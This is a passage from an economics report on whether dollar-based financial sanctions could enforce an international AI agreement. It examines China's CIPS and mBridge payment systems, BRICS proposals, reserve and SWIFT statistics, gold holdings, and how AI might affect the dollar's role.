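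By November 2025 mBridge had handled 4,047 payments worth 387.2 billion yuan, according to a Chinese central banker cited by Chorzempa. That total value is less than half of what CIPS handled on an average day in March 2026. Renminbi made up 95.3 percent of the value, so the other members seem to use the platform almost entirely for business with China.

But it may be growing quickly. Kim reports a later official figure of close to 500 billion yuan from June 2024 to the end of 2025. If both counts start from the same date, roughly 100 billion yuan came in the last weeks of 2025. By then 49 commercial banks, 21 of them foreign, had joined or were about to.

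Washington can most easily put pressure on those foreign banks, because many of them need dollars. Sanctioning the platform itself would be much harder. Its operators include the central banks of two countries that buy American weapons and keep large reserves in dollars, and punishing them would endanger those ties as well as the violator's payments.

China is also building a separate platform for sending digital renminbi abroad. Xinhua (2026) reported that 26 financial institutions signed up as direct participants in June 2026. Many were Chinese banks' branches in countries such as Thailand, Laos and Qatar.

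### BRICS plans

News reports often mention BRICS systems alongside CIPS and mBridge as if a bank could use any of them. The three best-known names refer to proposals:

- BRICS Bridge would link the members' central-bank digital currencies.
- BRICS Pay would let people and companies in one member country pay those in another in their own currencies. Its promoters demonstrated a version in Moscow in 2024.
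- A common unit, which some versions would back partly with gold, would give members a shared way to price trade.

The group's formal statements are much more cautious. In its 2024 Kazan declaration, the group described its cross-border payments initiative as voluntary and non-binding, and in its 2025 Rio de Janeiro declaration, it told finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the initiative. Brazil, which chaired the group in 2025, left a common currency off the agenda. In August 2026 the members were still discussing how to connect their fast-payment systems and digital currencies, according to a Reuters report cited in HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區*.

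Connecting the systems might speed up payments, but it wouldn't stop countries from accumulating currencies they can't use. In 2023 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks and couldn't use them. The rupees had built up because Russia sold India a lot of oil and bought little in return. Russia couldn't easily pass them on to China, because China also sells India far more than it buys.

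### Spending 100 million yuan outside China

The Brazilian mining company has a milder version of Russia's problem. It has received 100 million yuan and wants to buy a rock crusher from a German manufacturer. It has several options:

1. It can buy a Chinese crusher instead. It then needs no other currency, but it doesn't get the machine it wanted.
2. It can offer the German company yuan. The German company may agree if it has bills to pay in China, and will otherwise ask for a higher price or refuse.
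3. It can exchange the yuan for euros. Its bank will probably buy dollars first, because the dollar was on the other side of 96 percent of renminbi trades between institutions in 2025, according to a survey that Greene cites.
4. It can keep the yuan until it needs something from China.

If changing yuan into dollars costs 0.3 percent and changing dollars into euros costs another 0.1 percent, the third option costs about 400,000 yuan, or $60,000. Those rates are guesses, but a lawful exporter could absorb a cost of that size. A sanctioned exporter has a much bigger problem, because the exchange brings it back into the dollar system it was trying to avoid. Greene cites reports that Iran has lost as much as 30 to 50 percent of its oil's market price in obtaining dollars and euros. That is well above the quarter suggested by the earlier oil cargo example, although the worst cases may not be typical.

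Holding renminbi is also unattractive, because Chinese government bonds pay less than American ones and China restricts how foreigners move money in and out of its markets. In mid-2025 foreigners held about $1 trillion of shares and bonds in mainland China, compared with almost $34 trillion of US shares and long-term debt. According to China's former central bank governor Zhou Xiaochuan, foreign firms often avoid the problem by buying renminbi just before they have to pay and holding none for long.

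The problem grows when a whole country sells more to China than it buys. A country with a surplus of 10 billion yuan a year would have 50 billion after five years, and its exporters can't reduce that total by selling yuan to each other. García Herrero, in *China’s Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System*, describes the renminbi's use abroad as a "closed loop", in which Chinese institutions issue most of the debt, buy most of it and run the systems that clear it.

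Other countries have too little renminbi. Greene reports that in March 2026 Russian banks did not have enough to meet their customers' demand. A bank could in principle help both a Brazilian exporter and a Russian importer by matching them, but it might lose its dollar accounts for dealing with Russia.

Central-bank swap lines help countries that are short of renminbi, but not a country with 50 billion unwanted yuan. In a swap, China's central bank lends renminbi to a foreign central bank, takes that country's currency as security, and reverses the exchange later. Chorzempa reports that China has such agreements with nearly 40 partners, worth around $600 billion. Borrowers have mostly used them in a crisis, and some have promptly exchanged the renminbi for dollars.

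In June 2026 China's central bank announced a facility that will let foreign central banks and sovereign funds borrow renminbi against their Chinese bonds, so they won't have to sell the bonds when they need cash. This could make surplus balances somewhat safer to hold, but private firms can't use the facility, and it lends only renminbi.

Foreigners can get out of yuan by buying gold on the Shanghai Gold Exchange's international market, and gold has buyers almost everywhere. At $4,000 an ounce, the mining company's $15 million would buy about 117 kilograms, which it could ship to Dubai and sell. It would have to pay for transport, insurance and storage, and the price might fall on the way. A sanctioned buyer would also need a refiner or dealer willing to take the gold, and many of the larger ones would risk losing their bank accounts, especially now that secondary sanctions cover Iran's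 gold sector.

### A channel large enough for one violator

CIPS lets Chinese companies and their trading partners settle renminbi bills without dollar clearing, and the renminbi's share in the settlement of China's trade rose from 18 percent in 2022 to 28 percent in the first half of 2025, according to official data cited by Chorzempa. CIPS also gives foreign banks a route they could switch to in an emergency. Standard Chartered economist Ding Shuang argues that the steady growth in its membership may therefore matter more than the annual value of its payments.

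A payment system that avoids the dollar can be useful to a state even if it never uses it. In April 2026, officials from the United Arab Emirates reportedly warned Washington that they might have to use renminbi for oil payments if their reserves became too strained, and suggested that a dollar swap line would prevent this. By May, the two governments were negotiating a swap line.

A violator needs to move much less money than a country does. Based on totals from HK01, the average CIPS payment in the first seven months of 2026 was about 23 million yuan, or $3.4 million. Buying the $3 billion cluster in the earlier example would take fewer than 900 payments of that size, and CIPS handled about 36,000 payments a day in March, according to FXC Intelligence. Buying the 240 chips would take about two payments. Even on mBridge, the price of the cluster would equal only 4 percent of the value handled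 up to the end of 2025.

A violator is therefore limited less by the size of the channel than by what it wants to buy. A government in Central Asia that sells gas to China could pay a Chinese company in yuan for servers with Huawei chips, without changing the money into another currency. If it used one of China's small regional banks, that bank might have little dollar business to lose. If the seller also had an account there, the payment wouldn't need CIPS. Iran already spends some of its oil money on Chinese contractors and imports, according to Atlantic Council research cited by Taipei Times (2026).

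Buying Nvidia chips from a reseller in Dubai would cost more, because the reseller would probably want dirhams or dollars and the violator would have to exchange its yuan for them. If it lost 30 to 50 percent in the exchange, as Iran reportedly has at worst, it would need $4.3 billion to $6 billion worth of yuan to buy the $3 billion cluster. For the 240 chips it would need $11 million to $15 million worth, which a small state could easily afford.

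Avoiding the dollar in this way makes the violator dependent on China instead. Liu notes that Chinese banks must also check their customers, and that rules in effect since January 2026 let them refuse a payment or close an account if they can't resolve a suspicion of money laundering. Some governments dislike this dependence, and Indian officials reportedly discouraged the use of renminbi in 2023.

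If China had joined an AI agreement, the dependence could help enforce it. China's central bank could order Bank D to refuse the Central Asian government's payments, and Chinese regulators could reach the small regional banks that Washington can't. Beijing could then use payments to put pressure on foreign violators that relied on Chinese goods, though not on an American laboratory. If China stayed outside the agreement or was backing the violator, the same banks could keep processing the payments.

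## Measuring the move away from the dollar

De-dollarization can mean a fall in the dollar's share of reserves, payments, trade invoicing or lending, and these shares have not moved together. Central banks keep a smaller share of their reserves in dollars than they did in 1999, while the dollar's share of payments over SWIFT has risen since 2016.

| What is measured | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
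|---|---|---|
| Dollar share of currency reserves | 71.2% (start of 1999) | 56.7% (June 2026) |
| Currency trades with the dollar on one side | 89.9% (2001) | 89.2% (April 2025) |
| Dollar share of SWIFT payments, by value | 43.0% (January 2016) | 51.3% (October 2026) |
| Dollar share of EU imports from outside the EU | More than half (2016) | More than half (2025) |
| Dollar share of international bank lending | Roughly 55 to 60% (2000) | Roughly 55 to 60% (2025) |
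| Gold as a share of currency reserves and gold together | About 9% (2015) | About 27% (early 2026) |

### Reserves and the valuation effect

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the currency composition of the world's foreign-exchange reserves every quarter in a dataset called COFER. COFER relies on voluntary reports from 149 economies (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025, *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*). These reports are confidential, so outsiders can see the world total in it but not an individual country's figures.

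At the end of June 2026, central banks held $13.22 trillion of foreign currency, 56.7 percent of it in dollars and 20.6 percent in euros, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf*. The dollar's share was 71.19 percent at the beginning of 1999 (Anews, *US dollars share of global reserves shrinks amid policy uncertainty*, 2026), but that was a high starting point. *Status of US Dollar as Global Reserve Currency* (Richter, 2026) notes that the share fell below half in 1990 and later recovered. It also shows that central banks held about as many dollars at the end of 2025 as in 2014; the dollar lost share because they added other currencies.

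COFER values everything in dollars, so exchange rates can change the shares even if nobody trades. Suppose a central bank holds $60 and €40, and a euro is worth one dollar. Its dollar share is 60 percent. If the euro then rises by 10 percent, the €40 is worth $44, and the dollar share becomes

60 ÷ (60 + 44) ≈ 57.7 percent

The dollar's share of a central bank's reserves can fall because exchange rates change, even if the bank has sold nothing. To find out whether central banks have moved out of dollars, an analyst has to value their holdings at the same exchange rates in both periods.

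The reported dollar share of reserves fell from 57.79 to 56.32 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Exchange rates explained nearly 92 percent of the fall, Alpha Southeast Asia reported, which leaves a real decline of only about 0.12 percentage points. The IMF later changed its method to include estimates for reserves whose currency it didn't know. Nephew, Vu and Wei (2025), in *IMF Data Brief*, then gave the dollar share for that quarter as 57.08 percent, a revision about six times the size of the real decline.

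In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, central banks added almost $100 billion in euros, mostly through purchases, while their dollar holdings barely changed. They diversified without selling dollars overall.

The dollar's share of total reserves also depends on how much of the total each country holds. Suppose two central banks each hold $100 billion of reserves, one with 70 percent in dollars and the other with 40 percent. Their combined dollar share is 55 percent. If the second bank doubles its reserves and keeps its own mix, the combined share falls to 50 percent. Steven Kamin, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Anadolu that something like this has happened with Switzerland, whose reserves grew and contain relatively few dollars.

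COFER also leaves out dollars that governments hold through other institutions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue that most of the growth has been in these holdings. China's banks report $3.3 trillion of foreign assets, almost as much as its central bank holds. About 70 percent of the commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55 percent of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which it disclosed the share. Japan's government pension fund increased its foreign portfolio from around $400 billion in 2014 to about $1 trillion.

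State banks' dollar holdings may matter more for sanctions than central bank reserves. A state bank with large dollar assets usually also has dollar debts and customers, so it has more to lose than a central bank if a correspondent account is closed.

### SWIFT payments and currency trading

The dollar's share of SWIFT payments was 51.3 percent in October 2026, and the euro's was 20.82 percent, the lowest on record. In January 2016 the figures were 42.96 and 29.43 percent, according to LeapRate's *SWIFT* (2016).

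A large part of this change may have come from the way Swift counts payments. The euro's share fell from about 31 to 24 percent between June and July 2023, a few months after the euro area's central banks moved their main payment system to a new message format. Europeans can't have changed their payment habits that much in a month. Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) warns that the currency shares it reports can shift when banks adopt new message types or change how much they use the network.

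The dollar's measured share also depends heavily on whether payments within the euro area are counted. If a Spanish shop pays a German supplier in euros, the payment crosses a border, but neither firm had much reason to consider dollars. Without such payments, the dollar's share in October rises to 60.64 percent and the euro's falls to 12.73 percent, according to Life.ru's *Доля евро в расчётах через SWIFT упала до исторического минимума*. An older SWIFT study, summarised by The Paypers, put the dollar at 51.9 percent of all payments in late 2014 but at 79.5 percent of payments between world regions, a still narrower category. Figures from different years are comparable only if they use the same definition.

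Monthly figures are also noisy. The dollar's share of SWIFT payments hit a record 52.09 percent in August 2026, fell to 49.63 percent in September (ПРАЙМ's *Доля доллара в расчетах через SWIFT в сентябре опустилась до 49,63%* (2026)), and recovered most of the loss in October.

SWIFT's data miss payments that banks arrange through other networks or within their own group. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, says the renminbi's share of global payments is 6 to 7 percent when banks' internal transfers and payments through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, are included, compared with 3 to 4 percent in SWIFT's data (Ding 2026, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*). Pan has an interest in reporting a high number, but SWIFT's data surely understate the renminbi's share.

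Even so, the correction lowers the dollar's share only slightly. Raising the renminbi's share from 2.95 to 6.5 percent would mean adding renminbi payments equal to about 3.8 percent of the original total, which would reduce the dollar's share from 51.3 to about 49.4 percent. The true fall would be smaller, because some dollar payments are also made outside SWIFT.

Currency trading shows almost no move away from the dollar. The BIS surveys dealers around the world every three years, and *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) reports that they traded $9.6 trillion a day that month, with the dollar on one side of 89.2 percent of trades. Each trade involves two currencies, so the shares add up to 200 percent, and the 89.2 percent is not comparable with the dollar's 56.7 percent share of reserves.

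The survey measures how often traders use the dollar, which can overstate demand for it. If a bank changes Thai baht into Brazilian reais by way of dollars, it makes two dollar trades for a customer who wanted no dollars. A fund that renews a one-day hedge throughout April adds to the total every day. April 2025 was also unusually busy because of US tariff announcements. The survey is still useful for judging how effective sanctions could be, because a firm that avoids dollars will struggle to exchange one small currency for another if nearly everyone else trades through dollars.

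### Trade invoices and loans

An invoice sets the currency in which a buyer owes money. Boz, Casas and colleagues compiled the main dataset on invoicing currencies in *Patterns in Invoicing Currency in Global Trade* (2020), covering more than 100 countries since 1990. They found that the dollar's role in invoicing was far larger than America's share of trade and that countries rarely changed invoicing currencies quickly. No monthly world figure exists, and many governments publish no invoicing data.

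The EU publishes figures on invoicing currency. More than half of its imports from outside the bloc are invoiced in dollars, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *De-dollarisation*. Oil prices can change this share even if no firm switches currency. For example, if a country imports €100 million of oil priced in dollars and €100 million of other goods priced in euros, half its imports are in dollars. A 50 percent rise in the oil price would raise that to 60 percent.

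Firms also sometimes invoice in one currency and pay in another. A Chinese refinery may agree a price for Iranian oil in dollars and pay in renminbi. Invoicing data would count that sale as dollar trade, even though the payment would not go through a New York bank.

Letters of credit and similar trade finance are worth tracking separately. In May 2026 the dollar accounted for 82.5 percent of the trade finance that banks arranged over Swift, and the renminbi for 7 percent. A supplier that uses these instruments needs a bank with good dollar access, though many regular trading partners pay on open account instead.

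Federal Reserve economists estimate that the dollar accounts for roughly 55 to 60 percent of international bank loans and deposits, a share that has changed little since 2000. The BIS separately counts dollar loans and bonds owed by companies and governments outside the United States. That debt rose from a little under $10 trillion in 2015 to about $14 trillion in 2025. The figures miss some lending by China's policy banks and by private funds.

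Total outstanding dollar loans fall slowly after firms stop borrowing dollars. If a group of firms has five-year dollar loans, taken out evenly over time, and stops borrowing dollars today, it will still owe four-fifths of the money a year from now. New lending is therefore a better early warning than the total outstanding. But old loans still give Washington leverage for as long as they last, because the borrowers need dollars to repay them.

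Borrowers can leave the dollar for reasons unrelated to sanctions. In 2025 Kenya converted three Chinese railway loans from dollars to renminbi because the interest was lower, and its government expected to save about $215 million a year.

### Gold's price and its quantity

Central banks hold roughly 36,000 tonnes of gold, which COFER doesn't include. They bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the earlier average, and still bought around 860 tonnes in 2025, according to the World Gold Council, an industry group. In its 2026 survey of 76 central banks, 89 percent expected official gold holdings to rise over the next year and 74 percent expected the dollar to lose share over five years (EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026)).

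Some headlines about gold mostly reflect its price. Minval Politika relayed a newsletter's claim that the dollar had fallen to 40 percent of global reserves while gold had reached 28 percent. The newsletter must have counted gold as part of reserves, which COFER doesn't do. Gold's price had also risen by 65 percent in 2025. The effect of that rise is easy to estimate by keeping the amount of gold and currency fixed:

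| | Gold at $2,600 an ounce | Gold at $4,290 an ounce |
|---|---|---|
| Currency reserves | $13.2 trillion | $13.2 trillion |
| 36,000 tonnes of gold | $3.0 trillion | $5.0 trillion |
| Gold's share of the total | 19% | 27% |
| Dollar's share of the total | 46% | 41% |

The higher price alone nearly accounts for the newsletter's figures. The 860 tonnes that central banks bought in 2025 added only about 2.4 percent to the stock. Tonnes are therefore the better measure of what central banks are doing, even though some buy in secret and the council has to estimate part of the total.

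Where a government keeps its gold matters for sanctions, because Washington could freeze bars in the vaults of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as easily as a bank deposit. A government that brings its gold home avoids this risk, but it still has to find a buyer when it needs money.

### Do sanctions push countries out of the dollar?

Countries under sanctions do seem to move more than others, but they account for only part of the global decline.

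Daniel McDowell, a political scientist, makes the fullest case that sanctions contribute to the move away from the dollar in *Bucking the Buck* (2023). He argues that sanctions add a political risk to the usual financial risks of using the dollar, and that governments respond to it. He compares countries named in US sanctions orders with others, and looks closely at cases such as Russia and Turkey. Governments under sanctions often bought gold and reduced their dollar reserves. They had less success in changing the currency of trade, because a central bank can sell its own Treasury bonds but can't easily make a foreign supplier accept roubles.

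*The Stealth Erosion of Dollar Dominance* (2022), an IMF working paper by Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell, found that about a quarter of the shift in reserves out of dollars since 1999 had gone into renminbi and the rest into the currencies of smaller economies, such as Canada, Australia and South Korea. It identified 46 central banks that had moved at least 5 percent of their reserves into these less traditional currencies. Better returns and easier trading are more likely reasons for most of this than fear of sanctions, since the countries issuing those currencies often join US sanctions.

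Their second paper, *Gold as International Reserves* (2023), found stronger signs of a sanctions effect. Fourteen countries, all emerging economies, had bought gold and raised its share of their reserves by at least five percentage points over two decades. In half of the ten largest yearly increases, the country had faced sanctions that year or the year before. Joint sanctions by the economies that issue the main reserve currencies seemed to have a larger effect than sanctions by one of them, probably because a country that only Washington has sanctioned can move its reserves into euros.

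These results show an association, and sanctions may not be the whole cause. Russia mines a lot of gold, and its central bank was buying heavily before the sanctions of 2014. Poland, a close US ally, was the largest reported buyer in both 2024 and 2025. Researchers also have to rely on the holdings that central banks publish, and the governments most worried about sanctions have good reason not to publish theirs.

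Friendly relations can influence a country's choice of reserve currency as much as fear of sanctions does. In *Mars or Mercury?* (2019), Eichengreen, Arnaud Mehl and Livia Chiţu studied the reserves of 19 countries before the First World War and found that a military alliance raised the share of an ally's currency in a country's reserves by about 30 percentage points. The effect is large, but the sample is small and the financial system was very different then. If the effect still holds to some degree, a president who alienated allies could weaken the dollar without imposing sanctions.

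A sanctioned country can quickly change the currency it uses for trade. *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (2023), by Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and colleagues, uses records of individual Russian imports to show that the share paid for in renminbi rose from about 3 percent before the 2022 invasion to about 20 percent by the end of that year. Sanctions risk can't explain the whole increase, because the war and the loss of Western suppliers changed what Russia bought as well as how it paid. Matvos and Neiman found that banks outside heavily sanctioned economies have barely moved towards the renminbi.

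So far, sanctions appear to have pushed mainly the countries they hit away from the dollar and encouraged some others to buy gold. This is reassuring for the dollar's global position, but less so for enforcing AI agreements, because the targets would come from the group most likely to leave the dollar.

### How an average can hide the firms that matter

A target's move out of dollars may barely change global figures. Russia's central bank, for example, moved about $100 billion out of dollars in the second quarter of 2018, which was less than 1 percent of the world's reserves at the time. The dollar share of Russia's own reserves fell from 46 percent in mid-2017 to about 11 percent by the start of 2022. Selling dollars did not protect the euros Russia had bought instead. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves after it invaded Ukraine, according to Mesirow's *Financial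 sanctions and the global dollar system*.

Russian firms have since gone much further. Реальное время's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до максимума с 2014 года* reports a Kremlin official's statement that the dollar and euro together had fallen to 15 percent of Russia's international settlements by the end of 2025. Moscow has an interest in exaggerating the decline, but the change is clearly large. Over the same years, the dollar's share of SWIFT payments reached a record high.

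A firm that leaves SWIFT disappears from its statistics. Suppose SWIFT carries 1,000 payments of equal size, 513 of them in dollars. If a violator and its suppliers moved all five of their dollar payments to another network, SWIFT would record 508 dollar payments out of 995, or 51.1 percent. The dollar's share would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point, a tenth of its drop in September 2026.

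Suppliers' average dependence on the dollar can rise while U.S. leverage weakens. Suppose 20 distributors can supply advanced servers, and each needs dollars for 70 percent of its costs. A few years later, 18 of them need dollars for 80 percent of their costs, but the other two have moved almost entirely to renminbi and need dollars for only 5 percent. The average has risen to 72.5 percent, but a violator can now buy from the two distributors that have little to fear from U.S. sanctions, and it doesn't need the other 18 unless its order is very large.

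### Five indicators for an enforcer

An enforcer would therefore learn more from the banks and suppliers that a violator might use than from the dollar's world share. Five indicators would cover most of what it needs:

| Indicator | Where to find it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar and renminbi correspondents of the suppliers' banks | Bank directories and payment records | A bank adds renminbi correspondents and lets its dollar accounts lapse |
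| Currency of invoices for chips, servers and cooling equipment | Customs records and company accounts | The dollar share falls for these goods but not for others |
| New dollar borrowing by suppliers and cloud companies | Loan and bond records | Firms refinance in renminbi before their dollar loans are due |
| What a sanctioned seller loses when it changes renminbi into dollars or dirhams | Traders, court papers and informants | The loss falls from Iran's reported 30 to 50 percent towards the ordinary cost of under 1 percent |
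| Reserves and gold that the agreement's members could freeze | Central-bank reports and gold-shipping records | A government moves its gold home or its deposits to a non-member |

The first row is the most useful for predicting what a bank will do, because it helps to estimate D, the value of the dollar access the bank would lose. The fourth row may give the earliest sign that evasion has become practical for large purchases, because a low conversion cost would mean that many dealers were willing to take the risk.

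Some popular indicators, such as announcements of currency swap agreements, would add little. In June 2026, foreign central banks had drawn only 132.8 billion of the roughly 4.5 trillion yuan available through yuan swap agreements, about 3 percent, according to Caixin's summary of Pan's speech.

An enforcer would also have to rule out ordinary commercial reasons for moving away from the dollar. If Malaysian server distributors started borrowing in renminbi, the enforcer could compare them with Malaysian furniture makers of a similar size. If both groups switched, lower Chinese interest rates would be a likely explanation, but if only the distributors did, they might be preparing for sanctions.

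Invoices and bank records are mostly confidential, so members of an AI agreement would have to decide in advance who could see them. Collecting the first figures before anyone is accused would help, since a supplier that expects sanctions has a strong incentive to stop reporting. The enforcer could publish totals for each industry, but naming the suppliers that had stopped needing dollars would show a violator which ones to approach.

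## Whether dollar leverage would last in an economy changed by AI

An enforcer who followed those indicators would know how much a violator's suppliers need dollars now. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and AI may change the economy even if an agreement limits the most powerful systems. By 2026 economists and central bankers had begun to discuss how this could affect the dollar. They had good statistics on flows of money into American shares, and models of what would happen if foreigners stopped buying US assets, but most claims that AI would create or destroy demand for dollars were still conjecture.

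### What keeps the dollar in use

A Thai exporter accepts dollars partly because almost everyone she deals with will take them. Each new user makes the currency more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. *Trade Networks and the Rise of a Dominant Currency* (2025) models this effect. Firms at the centre of world trade prefer a currency that is easy to exchange, and their use of it makes it even easier to exchange. This feedback helps explain why the renminbi lags behind the dollar, even though China has had a larger share of world trade than the United States since 2013.

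Payment systems strengthen the effect. In 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt Bank while banks in New York were still open, and banks that had already paid Herstatt never received the money it owed them in return. A system called CLS now prevents this by settling both sides of a currency trade together. According to *The Dollar's Dominance* (Schenk 2026), CLS covers only 18 currencies, and the renminbi is not one of them.

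Countries that earn dollars also need somewhere safe to keep them. The US Treasury market is enormous and open to foreigners, as Axios notes, so a central bank can invest $10 billion and withdraw it quickly. The euro area has no common government debt on that scale, and China restricts how money crosses its border.

Savers must also trust US courts and officials to respect their property. A lecture published by the BIS (2025) warned that the US government's approach, combined with weaker US institutions, could break up financial markets and shrink the dollar's role.

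Governments tend to hold the currencies of their military allies. Eichengreen and colleagues, who studied alliances before the First World War, estimated that long-term American interest rates could rise by up to 0.8 percentage points if the United States withdrew from world affairs.

### How long sterling took to decline

The pound is the only leading international currency to have lost its place in the last two centuries. Historians disagree about when this happened. *The Rise and Fall of the Dollar*, by the economists Barry Eichengreen and Marc Flandreau, finds that the dollar first overtook sterling in central bank reserves in the mid-1920s. Schenk's *The Decline of Sterling* follows the pound's thirty-year retreat after 1945.

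Sterling made up a very high share of reserves just after the Second World War, but much of it was war debt. At the end of 1945, Britain owed £3.7 billion to foreign holders of sterling and had only £620 million in gold and dollars.

Avaro (2024), in *Zombie International Currency*, used archives to work out what individual central banks held in reserve. Sterling made up less than 10 percent of Western European reserves from 1952, but stayed above 60 percent until 1967 in the sterling area, which was mostly Commonwealth countries and colonies. Avaro argues that Britain kept the sterling area's share high with exchange controls, commercial threats and sanctions. Countries that managed to leave the area soon reduced their sterling holdings.

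So the world total fell slowly, but the countries that were free to leave did so in about seven years. If the dollar declined in the same way, Washington could lose its leverage over some countries long before the dollar's average share fell far. Threats might delay this. In 2024, for example, Donald Trump warned BRICS countries that he would impose 100 percent tariffs if they created a rival currency. But such threats also signal that Washington doubts countries would keep using the dollar by choice.

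Britain also drove some business away from sterling in 1957, when it restricted the currency's use in financing trade between other countries and banks in London turned to the dollar. US secondary sanctions similarly restrict trade between foreigners, but banks that want to leave the dollar now have no alternative as good as the dollar was in 1957.

### American AI companies and the demand for dollars

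The AI boom has brought a lot of foreign money into the United States. In July 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reported record net foreign purchases of US shares over the previous 12 months. Most of the buyers had not hedged against a fall in the dollar. When a Danish pension fund buys $100 million of Nvidia shares without a hedge, it must first buy that amount in dollars, which supports the currency.

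These purchases help finance the US current-account deficit, the gap between what the country pays foreigners and what it earns from them. The deficit equals about 0.9 percent of the world economy and is by far the largest of any country, according to the IMF's *Rising Global Imbalances Underscore Need to Confront Domestic Distortions* (2026).

Some economists expect AI to create a more lasting demand for dollars. In an article for Project Syndicate (2026), economists at AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, compare computing power with oil. If companies everywhere rent compute from American firms at dollar prices, they will need a steady supply of dollars. Agarwala (2026), in *The Monetary Order of the AI Age*, calls this the "compute-dollar" and argues that it will be harder for buyers to escape than dollar pricing of oil, because cloud billing and online marketplaces already use dollars.

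This seems too strong, since a cloud company can change the currency on its bills much more easily than it can move a data centre. The sums may also be modest. If foreigners paid $500 billion a year for American AI services, which is a guess, that would equal roughly 1.5 percent of world trade. And oil exporters held their dollars abroad, where banks could lend them to other countries, whereas payments to an American cloud company go straight to the United States. The Straits Times' *From petrodollar to AI dollar* also doubts that AI could fully replace oil's role.

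For sanctions, though, who the customers are matters more than how much they spend in total. Once a Malaysian bank's clients pay monthly bills to American cloud companies, the bank has more to lose if its dollar account is closed, even if those bills are tiny compared with world trade.

Dollar stablecoins could also add to demand for Treasuries. Agarwala reports that Tether's exposure to Treasuries grew from $113 billion at the end of 2024 to $141 billion by late 2025. That is only about half a percent of the $30 trillion US debt, so Tether adds far more to US leverage by freezing tokens than by lending to the government.

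### If investors lose faith in AI

The same foreign investors, who came for AI profits, may sell if those profits disappoint. Slok warned that disappointing AI returns would put the dollar at serious risk, and Deutsche Bank's Mallika Sachdeva thinks the currency is starting to behave like a technology share. In earlier downturns, by contrast, foreigners often bought Treasuries for safety, which supported the dollar.

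Fortune (2026) reported that the Bank for International Settlements has compared the boom with the canal and railway manias and the dot-com bubble, all of which ended in a fall in investment. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh is generally optimistic about AI but has acknowledged the danger of a steep fall in share prices, according to *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

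The dollar rose in the 2008 crisis because investors who had borrowed dollars to buy assets elsewhere had to repay their loans, not because investors ran to the dollar in a panic, as is often claimed. Brad Setser has shown that foreigners pulled money out of the United States that year, according to GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust*. An AI crash might not produce the same rush to repay.

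A weaker dollar would not do much harm to secondary sanctions by itself. If the dollar fell by 20 percent, a bank in Kuala Lumpur would still need its New York account to settle its customers' dollar payments. The dollar lost value for several years after the dot-com crash without losing its place in payments.

The dollar might fall less than expected even if foreign demand for US assets disappeared completely. In a model by the economist Arvind Krishnamurthy, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), it falls by about 7.6 percent, and US borrowing costs rise by nearly one percentage point. On $30 trillion of debt, an increase of a full point would eventually cost the government about $300 billion a year.

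That cost could do more damage to the dollar than the crash itself. A government short of money might tax foreign holders of its debt or pay them late, and Schenk counts such threats among the recent shocks to confidence in the dollar. The BIS (2026) already considers record public debt, together with hedge funds that borrow heavily, a growing threat to financial stability. Faster growth from AI could raise tax revenue and ease the strain, but if AI replaced many workers, the government might collect less income tax and spend more on benefits.

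### Payments by AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have started to pay for things. Agarwala describes x402, a payment method that the American crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. An agent requests data from a website, which replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and gets the data within about two seconds. By December 2025, x402 had processed 75 million transactions. Google introduced its own payment protocol for agents in September 2025, with about 60 partners.

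The number of payments is a poor measure of their total value. If the average x402 payment was ten cents, which is also a guess, the 75 million payments added up to $7.5 million, the price of the 240 chips in the earlier example.

The AMRO economists expect stablecoins to carry many more of these payments and to strengthen the dollar, because the first system that works well will attract the most users. Stablecoin issuers could freeze an AI agent's tokens just as they can freeze anyone else's.

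AI agents could also weaken the dollar's network effect. A human accounts department uses dollars partly out of habit and partly because managing ten currencies takes work. An agent could compare ten currencies for every payment with almost no extra work. Whether it does so will depend on who writes the software and which currencies sellers accept.

### Trading without a common currency

People exchange small currencies through the dollar because it reduces the number of markets they need. With 150 currencies there are 11,175 possible pairs, and most would have very few traders. If everyone goes through the dollar, 149 markets are enough.

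Better software could make some of the missing pairs usable. The Brazilian mining company in the earlier example had 100 million yuan and wanted a German rock crusher. A program with access to enough orders might find a German carmaker that needed yuan for parts from Hebei, and match the two companies without using dollars.

Lawful firms would save little, since the mining company's exchange cost only about $60,000. Software also couldn't have helped Russia spend its surplus rupees. A sanctioned seller could gain more, but it loses money mainly because dealers fear punishment.

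Even so, easier matching could reduce US leverage before anyone stops using dollars. In the earlier formula for a cut-off, suppose Washington's share w stays at 90 percent but AI makes switching easier and raises s from 3 to 4. The cost of the service after a cut-off then changes from

(1 − 0.9)^(−1/2) ≈ 3.2 times to (1 − 0.9)^(−1/3) ≈ 2.2 times

its normal level. With s still at 3, Washington's share would have to fall from 90 to about 78 percent to do the same damage to its leverage. Nobody has measured whether AI is raising s, and statistics on currency shares would not reveal it.

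### False companies and better detection

AI could do much of the clerical work behind an evasion network. A language model could produce the kind of invoices that Iran's helpers in Dubai wrote by hand, but for a thousand companies at once, with websites, emails and staff profiles to match. FinCEN has treated a small internet presence as a warning sign, but that sign stops being useful when anyone can create a convincing website in minutes.

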